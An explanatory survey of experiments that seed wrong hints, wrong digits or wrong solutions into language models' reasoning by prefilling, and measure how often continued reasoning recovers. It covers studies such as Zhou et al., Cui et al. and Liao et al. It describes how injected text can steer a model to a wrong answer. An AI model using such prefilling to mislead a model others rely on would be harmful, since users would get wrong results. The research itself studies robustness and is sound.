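# How language models respond to a seeded wrong hint in their reasoning, and whether continued reasoning corrects it

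## What is a seeded wrong hint, and how is recovery measured?

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and draws the next one, which then joins the text. If $q$ is the question and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens that follow it, the probability of the whole output is

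$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a wrong number at token 40 is still part of the input at token 4,000. The model can later write that the number was wrong, but can't delete it.

A *seeded error* is a wrong answer, step or solution that an experimenter places in a model's reasoning before letting the model continue. A seeded wrong hint is the smallest kind, a sentence that names a wrong answer. The experimenter knows where a seeded error is, whereas it is hard to find every mistake that a model makes on its own, or even to define one, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*

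Most of these experiments concern the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. An ordinary model writes a short chain, usually following a single approach. A *reasoning model* is trained further, largely by rewarding reasoning that ends in right answers, and writes a long chain with checks and changes of approach. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1. The model typically breaks a problem down, reaches an interim solution and then rechecks it, often several times, though the repeat checks can be rather similar. Words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", called *correction markers* here, often open these passages.

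Suppose a model is asked how many seats are free in a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats and 60 people seated. The hall has 408 seats, so the answer is 348. An experimenter starts the model's reasoning with "17 × 24 = 398", which is wrong. If the model subtracts 60 and answers 338, the error has *propagated*. If it writes "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so that makes 408" and answers 348, it has made a *correction*. If it reaches 348 without addressing the 398, that is a *bypass*. Corrections and bypasses both count as *recovery*.

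Experimenters usually plant the error by *prefilling*, which means writing the opening of the model's output and having the model continue as if it had written that opening itself. Reasoning models put their chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker. Yang, Lee and colleagues insert their text just after the opening marker and leave out the closing one, so that the model can go on reasoning. This works because the chain of thought is ordinary text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher shows with raw output from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The inserted text isn't labeled as someone else's, although the model might infer this from an unfamiliar style.

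### How the seeds differ

Experiments that seed an error can differ in, among other things, where they put it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In its simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model replies that the sum is 2 when the 3 is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the 3 is in its own answer. Other researchers plant the error inside the reasoning block, where a reasoning model does most of its checking. *Contextual Drag* (2026) puts whole wrong drafts in the context before the model works on a new solution, so the reasoning itself starts without a planted error.

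Seeded hints also vary in size. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, insert a claim to have found an earlier error, followed by "Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be W", where W is a wrong answer. The claim comes with no argument, so the model can check it only by solving the problem. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, insert a single faulty step or a made-up mathematical fact. Yang, Lee and colleagues insert an entire wrong solution, including the final answer, so a model that continues from it has a supporting line for every wrong number. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, use an unusual hint that falls between these sizes. They take the model's own correct closing summary, cut the sentences that announce the answer, and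 shift the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still occurs, which leaves the method right and changes only the number.

Studies also differ in when they insert the seed. Von Recum and colleagues intervene at five points, after roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of a chain of thought that had led to the right answer. A late seed therefore follows a long stretch of sound reasoning, which the model can still use because it stays in the input. Zhou and colleagues insert the hint only at points where the model would already answer correctly if stopped. Yang, Lee and colleagues place the seed at the very start, with only the question before it, as do Liao and colleagues.

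Researchers disagree most about who should write the seed. Yang, Lee and colleagues took their wrong solutions from a small, error-prone model that they did not test. Von Recum and colleagues object that this resembles an attack through the prompt more than a slip in reasoning, because the tested model wrote none of the text. In their own study, another model also writes the faulty step, but fits it to the tested model's chain of reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about using outside text. It compares such text with *resampling*, where the model writes many continuations and the experimenter picks one with the wanted property. In decision-making tasks, the outside text had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

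Tsui defends using foreign errors by arguing that a model may fail to correct its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to do so. If it corrects a planted error in the user's message but not the identical error in its own answer, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. This is a good argument for his comparison, but a weaker one for using foreign errors to measure how often a model catches the mistakes it makes in ordinary use.

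### Why most of the models have open weights

Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can run it on their own machine and write anything after the opening marker, but customers of closed models mostly can't. Yang, Lee and colleagues wanted to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had to leave them out. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's interface does not show the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the hosted models don't offer the raw chain of thought, as gpt-oss does.

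Anthropic did allow some prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response* explains how to write the start of a visible answer, but rules this out when extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, is on. Tsui could therefore prefill visible answers to test Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. Anthropic also returns the reasoning to programmers in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reject any request that sends back a reasoning block after the user has edited the text before it.

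The evidence on seeded reasoning comes mostly from open-weight models, many of them small. The main series of models in the study by Yang, Lee and colleagues ranges from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues tested their hint on a model with 1.5 billion.

### What the experimenters count

The simplest way to measure recovery is to compare a model's accuracy with the seed to its accuracy without it. The result depends heavily on which problems are included. Von Recum and colleagues keep only problems that every model in their study had solved, including 600 from mathematics competitions. They let each model continue eight times from each seed, and count it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight runs reach the right answer. When the seed is a wrong solution, Yang, Lee and colleagues keep only questions that their small model got wrong at least once in five tries,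 because they need a wrong solution to plant. Since the first filter favours problems well within the models' reach and the second drops some of the easiest, the two studies' recovery rates are not comparable, even apart from differences in the seeds.

Tsui divides a model's accuracy when the error is in its own answer by its accuracy when the same error is in the user's message, then subtracts the result from 1. If a model recovers from 20 per cent of the errors in its own answers and 80 per cent of those in users' messages, the score is 0.75.

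A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the seed, so some researchers count the share of runs that end on the seeded answer. After the hint used by Zhou and colleagues, 93.6 per cent of runs ended on the correct answer, 5.0 per cent on W, and about 1 per cent on another wrong answer. The 5 per cent probably slightly overstates the hint's effect, because in 60 of the 90 cases W was already the model's most common wrong answer to that problem.

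Measured recovery depends heavily on when the answer is taken. A *forced answer* is the one the model gives when the experimenter interrupts its reasoning and makes it answer. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), for instance, describes prompting for the answer with a phrase like "Therefore, the answer is". A *continued answer* is the one the model gives after it is allowed to finish reasoning. Zhou and colleagues measured both from the same points. Immediately after the hint, 32.2 per cent of forced answers were right and 64.4 per cent matched the hinted wrong answer, W. Of the continued answers, 93.6 per cent were right, compared with 94.4 per cent from the same points without a hint. Both measurements are needed because the forced answers alone would suggest that the hint had a lasting effect, and the continued answers alone would barely show any effect.

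Both numbers have limitations. When Zhou and colleagues cut off 160 chains without adding a request for an answer, 69 per cent gave none, so forced answers are partly a result of the request. Continued answers can also be forced, because any chain that used up its 4,096 tokens was made to give an answer.

Finally, a researcher can start some runs from a correct seed and others from a wrong one, then compare their final answers. Liao and colleagues did this with two models on questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer in 94.8 per cent of runs seeded with a correct first step and 28.5 per cent of runs seeded with an altered one. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the figures were 71.4 and 37.0 per cent. These gaps of 66 and 34 points combine the harm from the wrong seed with the help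 from the correct one, which contains a finished solution.

### A two-state illustration

A small model shows what such a gap can reveal. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that a chain of thought contains $n$ checks, and that before each check the model's current answer is either right or wrong. At each check a wrong answer turns right with probability $b$, and a right answer turns wrong with probability $a$. If $p_n$ is the probability of being right after $n$ checks, then

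$$p_{n+1}=(1-a)\,p_n+b\,(1-p_n).$$

Starting from a wrong answer, $p_0=0$, this gives

$$p_n=\frac{b}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right].$$

Starting from a right answer, $p_0=1$, it gives the same expression plus $(1-a-b)^n$. That extra term is the gap between right and wrong starts.

| $a$ | $b$ | Wrong start, right after 5 checks | Wrong start, right after 10 | Right start, right after 10 | Gap after 10, in points |
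|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 65% | 83% | 92% | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 5% | 9% | 82% | 74 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 46% | 50% | 50% | under 1 |

(Because of rounding, a gap can differ by a point from the difference between the columns.)

The start hardly matters after ten checks with $b=0.2$, but with $b=0.01$ it almost entirely determines the answer, and the accuracy gap between the two starts would take about 82 checks to shrink to 8 points. This is *lock-in*, where a wrong start still determines the answer after much further reasoning. In the last row, accuracy is equally poor from both starts, so the seed does not explain the low accuracy.

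A gap is a sign of lock-in only if it persists through long reasoning. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, the DeepSeek model wrote about 1,100 tokens on average after the wrong first step, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100. DeepSeek's gap was larger, but this may partly be because the model stopped early. Qwen3-8B's gap is the better candidate for lock-in because it persisted through much more reasoning.

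Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a recurrence of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. In their version, a model keeps a right answer with probability $1-a$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $b$, and accuracy approaches the same limit, $b/(a+b)$. They tested it by asking models the same question again for five rounds, and the predicted curves fitted the results closely. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, so there was no lock-in. But in each round the model received only its latest answer. They leave open the case of a chain of thought, where all the earlier reasoning stays in the context.

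The illustration treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, which is its weak point. Zhou and colleagues give a more general version in which both probabilities depend on the whole text so far. $b$ may fall as later steps build on the error, because once the model in the seating problem has written 338 in three places, a check that compares one line with another will find that they agree. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long chains of simple tasks, where a model's past errors make new ones more likely and letting it see fewer past steps improves performance. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the same work as showing that the effect disappears when the model reasons before it answers, so it may not carry over to reasoning models.

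The illustration also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every problem. An average gap of 34 points could mean that a little of the wrong start's effect persists on every problem, or that the model never recovers on a third of them and recovers completely on the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that $a$ was similarly uneven across problems in runs without a hint. They ran 367 problems eight times each, and ten of the problems produced 40 per cent of the cases in which the model had a right answer early on but finished with a wrong one.

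## What does one planted wrong answer do?

The hint that Zhou and colleagues inserted made most answers wrong when the model was forced to answer immediately, but changed very few when the model continued reasoning. This is a fairly easy test, because the hint arrives when the model can already answer correctly. In another experiment, which placed a wrong number at the end of a finished calculation, much larger models often adopted that number.

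### A hint that arrives after the right answer

Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five difficulty levels. The model wrote one chain of thought per problem, up to 4,096 tokens long. Every 512 tokens, the researchers forced the model to answer on a separate branch, which did not affect the original chain. In 379 chains, at least one forced answer was correct by token 2,048. The researchers marked the first correct forced answer in each of these chains without looking at how the chain ended, then randomly chose 96 of these points for the test. They excluded six that had no suitable wrong answer, W. If the model had never given a wrong answer of its own, W was the correct answer plus one.

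To force an answer, the researchers close the reasoning block, write "Final Answer" and open the answer box. The model then generates at most 48 tokens, choosing the most likely token each time. That is too few to rework a competition problem, and the last sentence before the request states what the answer should be. Unsurprisingly, most forced answers were W.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether doubt alone, without a wrong number, would change the model's answer. At all 96 points, they inserted a claim that the answer was incorrect and a promise to redo the solution, but gave no replacement. Forced answers were still right in 91.7 per cent of cases, so telling the model that it had made a mistake had little effect without another number to give as the answer.

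The model continued its answers with its original sampling settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which leave some randomness but exclude the least likely tokens) and what remained of its 4,096 tokens. The hint lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.7, so a small harmful effect can't be ruled out. The reported rates fit four continuations per point, or 360 in all, which would mean three fewer right answers with the hint. After the bare claim of a mistake, 95.8 per cent of continued answers were right, against 94.8 per cent without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

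### What the two readouts measure

Zhou and colleagues call the probability that a forced answer is right the *commitment*, $\pi_t$, and the probability that the continued answer will be right the *verdict*, $\Phi_t$, where $t$ is a point in the chain. The commitment concerns the answer available now. The verdict is a forecast that averages over everything the model might still write, including any later checks. Let $d_s$ be the change in commitment that one would expect at step $s$, given the text so far. Then

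$$\pi_t-\Phi_t=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\ge t} d_s \;\Big|\; \text{text up to } t\Big].$$

The gap between the two is therefore the average net change that further reasoning would bring, with its sign reversed. Without the hint, all forced answers at the 90 points were right by design, while 94.4 per cent of continued answers were right, so further reasoning would lower accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average. After the hint, 32.2 per cent of forced answers and 93.6 per cent of continued answers were right, so further reasoning would raise accuracy by 61.4 percentage points on average.

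A study that stopped the model right after the hint would therefore find that the model adopts the wrong answer, while one that let it continue would find that it recovers. Early-exit methods face the same problem. They save tokens by ending the reasoning once the current answer looks good enough, so a rule that checks only the current answer could stop the model before it recovers.

The word "conserved" in the paper's title might suggest that the verdict had to survive the hint. Zhou and colleagues do prove that an exact forecast of final correctness has no predictable drift while the model writes:

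$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1}\mid \text{text up to } t]=\Phi_t.$$

The proof applies to text that the model samples from its own probabilities, but the hint came from outside, so the proof doesn't rule out an inserted sentence ruining the verdict. The verdict barely changed, but this was observed in one small model on problems it could usually solve.

Continued reasoning lowered accuracy more than the hint did. Without a hint, continuing from the full set of 379 starting points lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (interval 2.2 to 5.2). Most of the loss came from a few starting points. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the right answer, but at the 12 whose original chains had ended wrong, only 47.9 per cent of continuations did. The hint's effect may be just as uneven.

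When answers are forced at points along a long chain, accuracy among the chains still running can fall even as continued reasoning improves them, because chains that finish leave the average. Zhou and colleagues found that this accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Chains that continued reasoning improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished chains, most of which had right answers, lowered the average by 16.8 points. In all six models they tested, the chains still reasoning improved over the later part of the budget. The same could happen with seeded errors. If the runs that recover quickly also finish quickly, accuracy among the rest will fall with length even if no run gets worse.

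The main limit of the hint experiment is that the model had already produced up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before the hint, and this reasoning was good enough to give the right answer when asked. To recover, the model may only have needed to return to that reasoning, which is much easier than finding the right answer when a wrong one has been there from the start. Zhou and colleagues also scored only the final answers, so their result doesn't show whether the model corrected the hint or bypassed it.

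### One changed digit in a finished calculation

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, gave models reasoning with correct steps but wrong results. In their main example, DeepSeek-R1 multiplies 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and correctly gets 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of that product in the reasoning text, making it 159,973,389,714,262. They then sent the model the question again with the altered text, introduced by the words "Below is your previous thought", and let it continue reasoning.

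DeepSeek-R1 split the multiplication into parts and added them up. Its running total was correct up to 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. The correct sum was 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the planted number, 159,973,389,714,262. Cui and colleagues call this effect *Compromising Thought*, in which a model that can solve the problem adopts the wrong result from the text it was given, despite its own correct steps.

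They tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Doubao. They put the altered text in the prompt, so they could include closed models that don't allow prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 had written all the original reasoning, so the phrase "your previous thought" was false for the other models. They scored each model only on problems it had solved unaided.

Their measure takes some care to read. If the researchers alter $D$ digits and $k$ of the altered digits turn up in the model's answer, the rate is

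$$r=\frac{D}{2D-k}.$$

A model that adopts none of the altered digits scores 0.5, and one that adopts them all scores 1. (For a few badly confused answers, the researchers set the rate to 2.) An average of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the model was misled three times in four. If every run was all or nothing, it means half the time. These are the averages when the prompt contained no warning:

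| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Doubao | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Kimi k1.5 | – | – | 1.00 |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic columns average over alterations of one to six digits, and the word problems had one altered digit each. Cui and colleagues chose only six word problems, and most of the arithmetic averages match what a single run at each of the six alteration sizes would give. For example, 0.83 fits four full adoptions and two complete refusals. DeepSeek-R1's score on word problems seems to rest on only three of the six, because on the others it stopped without giving a final answer. It often did so when given its own earlier reasoning on a word problem, even unaltered. The experiment shows that strong models of early 2025 could adopt a wrong result over their own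 correct working, but the samples were too small to estimate precisely how often.

Cui and colleagues also compared altered numbers with altered structure. Earlier work on training had suggested that models learn more from the structure of a long chain of thought than from the correctness of its details. They started with addition chains that had an altered result, where the average rate was 0.875. Inserting irrelevant reasoning about angles lowered the rate to 0.75, as did deleting the self-verification passages. Deleting the self-reflection passages lowered it to 0.5, which is complete resistance. They conclude that the numbers at the ends of steps affect the outcome more than structure does.

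This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because every version contained the wrong number and the rate mainly measures how much of that number the model adopts. It shows that disturbing the structure didn't make the planted number more persuasive, not that structure matters less in general. It also doesn't contradict the work on training, since learning from flawed examples is a different process from reading one in a prompt. The rate may have dropped to 0.5 because the deleted passages had made the wrong number look double-checked. But an average of 0.875 could come from as few as four runs, three of which adopted the number, so it may be unwise to explain the pattern at all.

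### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since the model that nearly always recovered was by far the smaller. The label "your previous thought" may be part of the explanation for some models, because it could lead them to treat the text as settled. If so, a warning should help. When the prompt said that the earlier thinking was wrong and told the model to ignore it, o1's rate on addition fell from 0.67 to 0.50. But DeepSeek-R1's rate on addition stayed at 0.83, and Doubao and Kimi k1.5 stayed at 1.00 on the word problems.

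Cui and colleagues got a stronger effect by also writing the start of the model's reply, so that the model itself seemed to reject the earlier thinking. DeepSeek-R1 then resisted the wrong answer completely on addition and word problems. On multiplication, its average score rose to 1.08, above the score for full adoption, because some answers were now badly confused.

The location of the altered text is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy in Cui's experiment. Tsui found that models correct an error in the user's message more readily than the same error in their own answer, which should have made the error easier to correct for the models Cui tested. Liao and colleagues also saw accuracy fall substantially when they changed the final number inside a model's own reasoning block, with no label.

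The design of the alteration seems to deserve more of the blame. The hint used by Zhou and colleagues contradicts the reasoning before it, and the right answer is still easy to find. In the multiplication example, the altered number replaces the right one, follows from what looks like careful working, and differs from the truth by one part in 160 million. A rough estimate would agree with it. Only exact arithmetic and a digit-by-digit comparison would expose the error. Cui and colleagues found that models generally resisted better as the number of altered digits grew, with the label unchanged. In one word problem, a model noticed that its own total of $1,151,679,562 was $3,000 more than the total in the text, and kept its own. That gap is also small, but proportionally about 400 times larger than the one in the multiplication.

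The amount of new reasoning probably matters too. Cui and colleagues report response times for three word problems. DeepSeek-R1 originally took 80, 74 and 150 seconds. When given the altered text, it took 15, 18 and 14 seconds and adopted the wrong number. o3-mini took longer than before on all three and did not adopt the wrong number. If a model is allowed to continue reasoning but stops after a brief check, the result is much like forcing it to answer early. Three problems are weak evidence, however, and response times also depend on the provider's servers.

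To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to put the altered calculation inside the reasoning block and the bare hint in the prompt, using the same models and problems. Neither team ran that experiment, so the argument that the alteration's design explains the results relies on comparing experiments that differ in several other ways.

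## Can a model recover from a wrong start?

In the experiments by Zhou, Cui and their colleagues, the model's input already contained correct reasoning when the wrong number appeared. A model given a wrong start lacks this advantage because only the question in its input is reliable. Models can still recover, but how often they do depends heavily on how complete the wrong start is. Complete wrong solutions have cut accuracy to less than half its usual level, while after unfinished wrong first steps, most models have failed only a few of the problems they could otherwise solve.

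### Four kinds of bad start

Yang and colleagues prefilled the reasoning block with four kinds of text, which they call unhelpful thoughts. One of their questions gives the values of a degree-5 polynomial at 2 to 7 and asks for its value at 8, which is 3/56. An *uninformative* thought is rambling that would fit any question and gives no answer. An *irrelevant* thought is a solution to a different question, such as one about photosynthesis. A *misdirecting* thought is a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, here one that asks for the value of a degree-3 polynomial at 6. An *incorrect* thought is an attempt at the right question that reaches a wrong answer, here 1/9.

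Only the incorrect thoughts are seeded errors in the ordinary sense. The researchers generated them with the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model (1.5 billion parameters), at a temperature of 1.0 to make errors more likely. They could use only questions that this model had answered incorrectly at least once, which left 1,240 of the 2,064 questions, including only 146 of the 500 from MATH-500. The chain for the polynomial ends with a boxed 1/9, just after a statement that the calculation is correct.

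The study used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some experiments also included two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and LG's EXAONE Deep. The questions came from five datasets covering competition mathematics, science and programming.

Without a seed, every R1-Distill model averaged above 70 per cent. All four kinds of seeded thought lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it most. In the worst case, a model lost 92 per cent of its original accuracy, which would take a model from 75 per cent to 6 per cent.

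Part of this loss may come from models that stopped reasoning immediately, since nothing required them to continue and a boxed answer is a natural place to stop. Adding a sentence that reopened the question helped most with the incorrect and full misdirecting thoughts, which fits this explanation. But even then, accuracy reached at most about half of the baseline, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

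### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang and colleagues also showed the models each question with an unhelpful thought and asked them to classify the thought. For irrelevant thoughts, they asked whether the text had solved the given question or a different one. Large models were almost always right, but they often failed to recover when their own reasoning began with the same kind of text. The researchers conclude that being able to identify an unhelpful thought doesn't mean a model can recover from it.

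The comparison is a little unfair because the classification prompt mentions the possibility that the model is working on the wrong question. In the recovery test, the model has to consider that possibility without prompting. The gap may therefore mean that the model rarely checks for this error, rather than that it detects the error and continues anyway.

The gap is much smaller for incorrect thoughts, because the models were bad at both tasks. They judged wrong solutions much less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch. They were also much better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, which suggests that they tend to approve any solution that addresses the question. However, the prompt told the models not to solve the question themselves, and solving it is the surest way to check an answer. The test shows that they are poor at judging a solution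 by reading it, but it did not measure how well they would do if they could rework it.

### Starting on the wrong question

Most surprisingly, after irrelevant thoughts cut to 10 per cent of their full length, the smallest R1-Distill model (7B, based on Qwen) was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest (70B, based on Llama). The different base models could account for some of the difference, but larger models also did no better than smaller ones, and often worse, in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families. The pattern weakened as the irrelevant thoughts got longer, and at full length all sizes did about equally badly.

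Yang and colleagues read 30 successful and 30 failed runs in which the 70B model's reasoning began with a short irrelevant thought. In 16 of the successes, the model identified during its reasoning that it was on the wrong question and returned to the right one. In one of these, it wrote that the original question "was about number theory, not geometry". In nine other successes, it returned to the right question only in the visible answer, after the reasoning had ended. The remaining five were right by chance, for example on multiple-choice questions.

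In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued with the irrelevant question. In the other two, it returned to the right question but solved it incorrectly. The model stopped to reconsider its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but these checks covered only steps within the wrong problem and never returned to the user's question. Counting correction markers in these runs would therefore have badly overstated how much the model corrected itself.

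These readings cover one model and one kind of seed, an irrelevant thought. This is an unusual error because the model has lost track of the question, which it could fix by rereading the prompt. Rereading won't help much if the model has a wrong solution to the right question, since that solution already addresses the problem in the prompt.

### Do wrong first steps cause wrong answers?

Liao and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary runs, with nothing planted. They sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 AIME questions and defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively". They made the model answer at that point and compared that answer with its final one. They left out questions that a model always or never solved.

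For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 79.7 per cent when the forced answer after the first step was right and 39.7 per cent when it was wrong. This is a drop of 40 percentage points, or about half, not the 40 per cent drop reported in the paper. Across all questions, the correlation between a right first answer and a right final answer was 0.60.

Lower accuracy after a wrong first step doesn't show that the step caused the wrong answers, because hard questions tend to produce both. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the first step is right 80 per cent of the time and the final answer 90 per cent of the time. On hard ones, each is right 20 per cent of the time. Even if the first step had no influence on the final answer within either group, pooling the runs would give a final accuracy of 76 per cent after right first steps and 34 per cent after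 wrong ones, a gap of 42 points.

Liao and colleagues partly deal with this by grouping the questions according to how often the model solved them:

| Share of runs that solved the question | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, first step right | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, first step wrong | Qwen3-8B, first step right | Qwen3-8B, first step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| 33 to 67% | 80.2% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
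| Over 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| All questions | 79.7% | 39.7% | 68.5% | 56.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, the gap is about 12 points overall but only 5 within each group, so more than half of it seems to come from difficulty. For the 7B model, the gaps within groups are still 33 to 43 points. The groups are wide, so difficulty may vary somewhat within them, but this is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

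Even if the first step has a real effect, that effect may not come from an error. The forced answer may be wrong because the first step contains a mistake, or because the model switched approaches before finishing the first one, so a sound but unfinished first step would count as wrong. The researchers also found that the first step resembles the model's closing summary more than later steps do. This could mean that the first step influences everything after it, but the same pattern would appear if the model solved the problem straight away and spent the rest of the chain rechecking.

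### Restarting from the model's own failures

Comparing runs on the same question is a better way to rule out difficulty. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with R1-Distill-Qwen models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 question. For each model, they chose one wrong response to each of ten questions that the model had sometimes solved, kept the first 15 per cent of its tokens, and sampled 16 new continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than on the same questions without a fixed beginning. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was 19.88 points. The researchers call this the "Prefix Dominance Trap".

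The beginnings were the model's own writing, so von Recum's objection to text from another model doesn't apply. But there were only ten per model. The researchers selected them because the runs had failed and did not mark an error in any of them, so some may contain no mistake and just begin with an awkward method.

A short calculation shows how to read a gap of this kind. For a single question, let $\Phi$ be the probability that a run with a given beginning ends on the right answer. This is what Zhou and colleagues call the verdict, measured early in the chain. Let $p$ be the average of $\Phi$ over all the beginnings that the model might write. Beginnings with a low $\Phi$ are over-represented among failed runs, so if the new continuations use the same sampling settings as the original runs, their expected accuracy is

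$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi\mid\text{run failed}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Phi(1-\Phi)]}{1-p}=p-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)}{1-p}.$$

The gap is therefore $\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)/(1-p)$. It is zero if the beginning makes no difference to the outcome, and $p$ if the beginning determines it completely, because every $\Phi$ is then 0 or 1 and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the gap by $p$ gives the share of the variation between right and wrong runs that the beginning accounts for. For a question that a model solves 60 per cent of the time, a 20-point gap gives a share of one third.

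A bad beginning has a large effect for only the first 15 per cent of a text, but "trap" is a strong word for it because the model can still recover. In this example, the model would still reach the right answer in 40 per cent of runs from a beginning that had once led to failure. When parallel runs could read short summaries of one another's progress, the 14B model's gap shrank to 7.81 points.

### Changing only the number

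Liao and colleagues planted altered summaries that differ from the correct ones only in a wrong number, which isolates that number's effect. In one example, the model has found that a length is 100/13 and must add the numerator and denominator. The altered summary says that $m=100$, $n=13$ and $m+n=103$, which the model could check with one addition. The researchers also wrote "Alternatively" after the planted summary, which invites the model to try another approach.

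The first version of the paper, from June 2025, gave results for only two models, and both did badly. In the October version, Liao and colleagues extended the test to seven:

| Model | Right number | Wrong number | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
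| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

Of the seven models, the two original ones recover least often from a wrong number. The three largest recover in 75 to 86 per cent of runs, so the 28.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to reasoning models in general. Still, a 235-billion-parameter model answered wrongly in about a fifth of runs when the seed contained a complete, correct method with a single wrong sum.

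Larger models mostly did better here, which is the opposite of what happened with short irrelevant thoughts. The 1.5B model was an exception because it did better than the 7B model, but this may be an artefact. The seeds come from solutions that the model got right, and a weaker model gets fewer hard questions right, so its seeds probably come from easier questions.

The 7B model also wrote only about a tenth as much after these seeds as after its own wrong first steps in the unseeded runs, where it averaged about 11,300 tokens. The two sets of questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. A finished solution seems to make the model end its reasoning early, even when the next word is "Alternatively".

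### LaBoR

The June version of the paper also introduced LaBoR, a benchmark of unfinished wrong starts. Liao and colleagues collected recent competition problems and had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write up to eight first steps for each, stopping at "Alternatively", which gave 667 steps. They discarded those from which the model could already give the right answer when forced to answer, leaving 495. They then had the 7B and 14B models continue from each remaining step and discarded the steps from which either model got the right answer, leaving 301. From these they chose one at random for each question, for a total of 53 steps averaging 1,355 tokens.

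This procedure doesn't guarantee that a first step contains an error. In one of the two published examples, the model clearly makes a mistake by subtracting two lengths that it should add. The other example concerns a two-by-two grid of squares. The annotation lists as a mistake the assumption that each square has two shared sides and two unshared ones, but that assumption is true. It also lists an unnecessarily abstract description of the problem, which is a matter of taste. The two filtering models may have failed on this question because it was hard, regardless of the first step.

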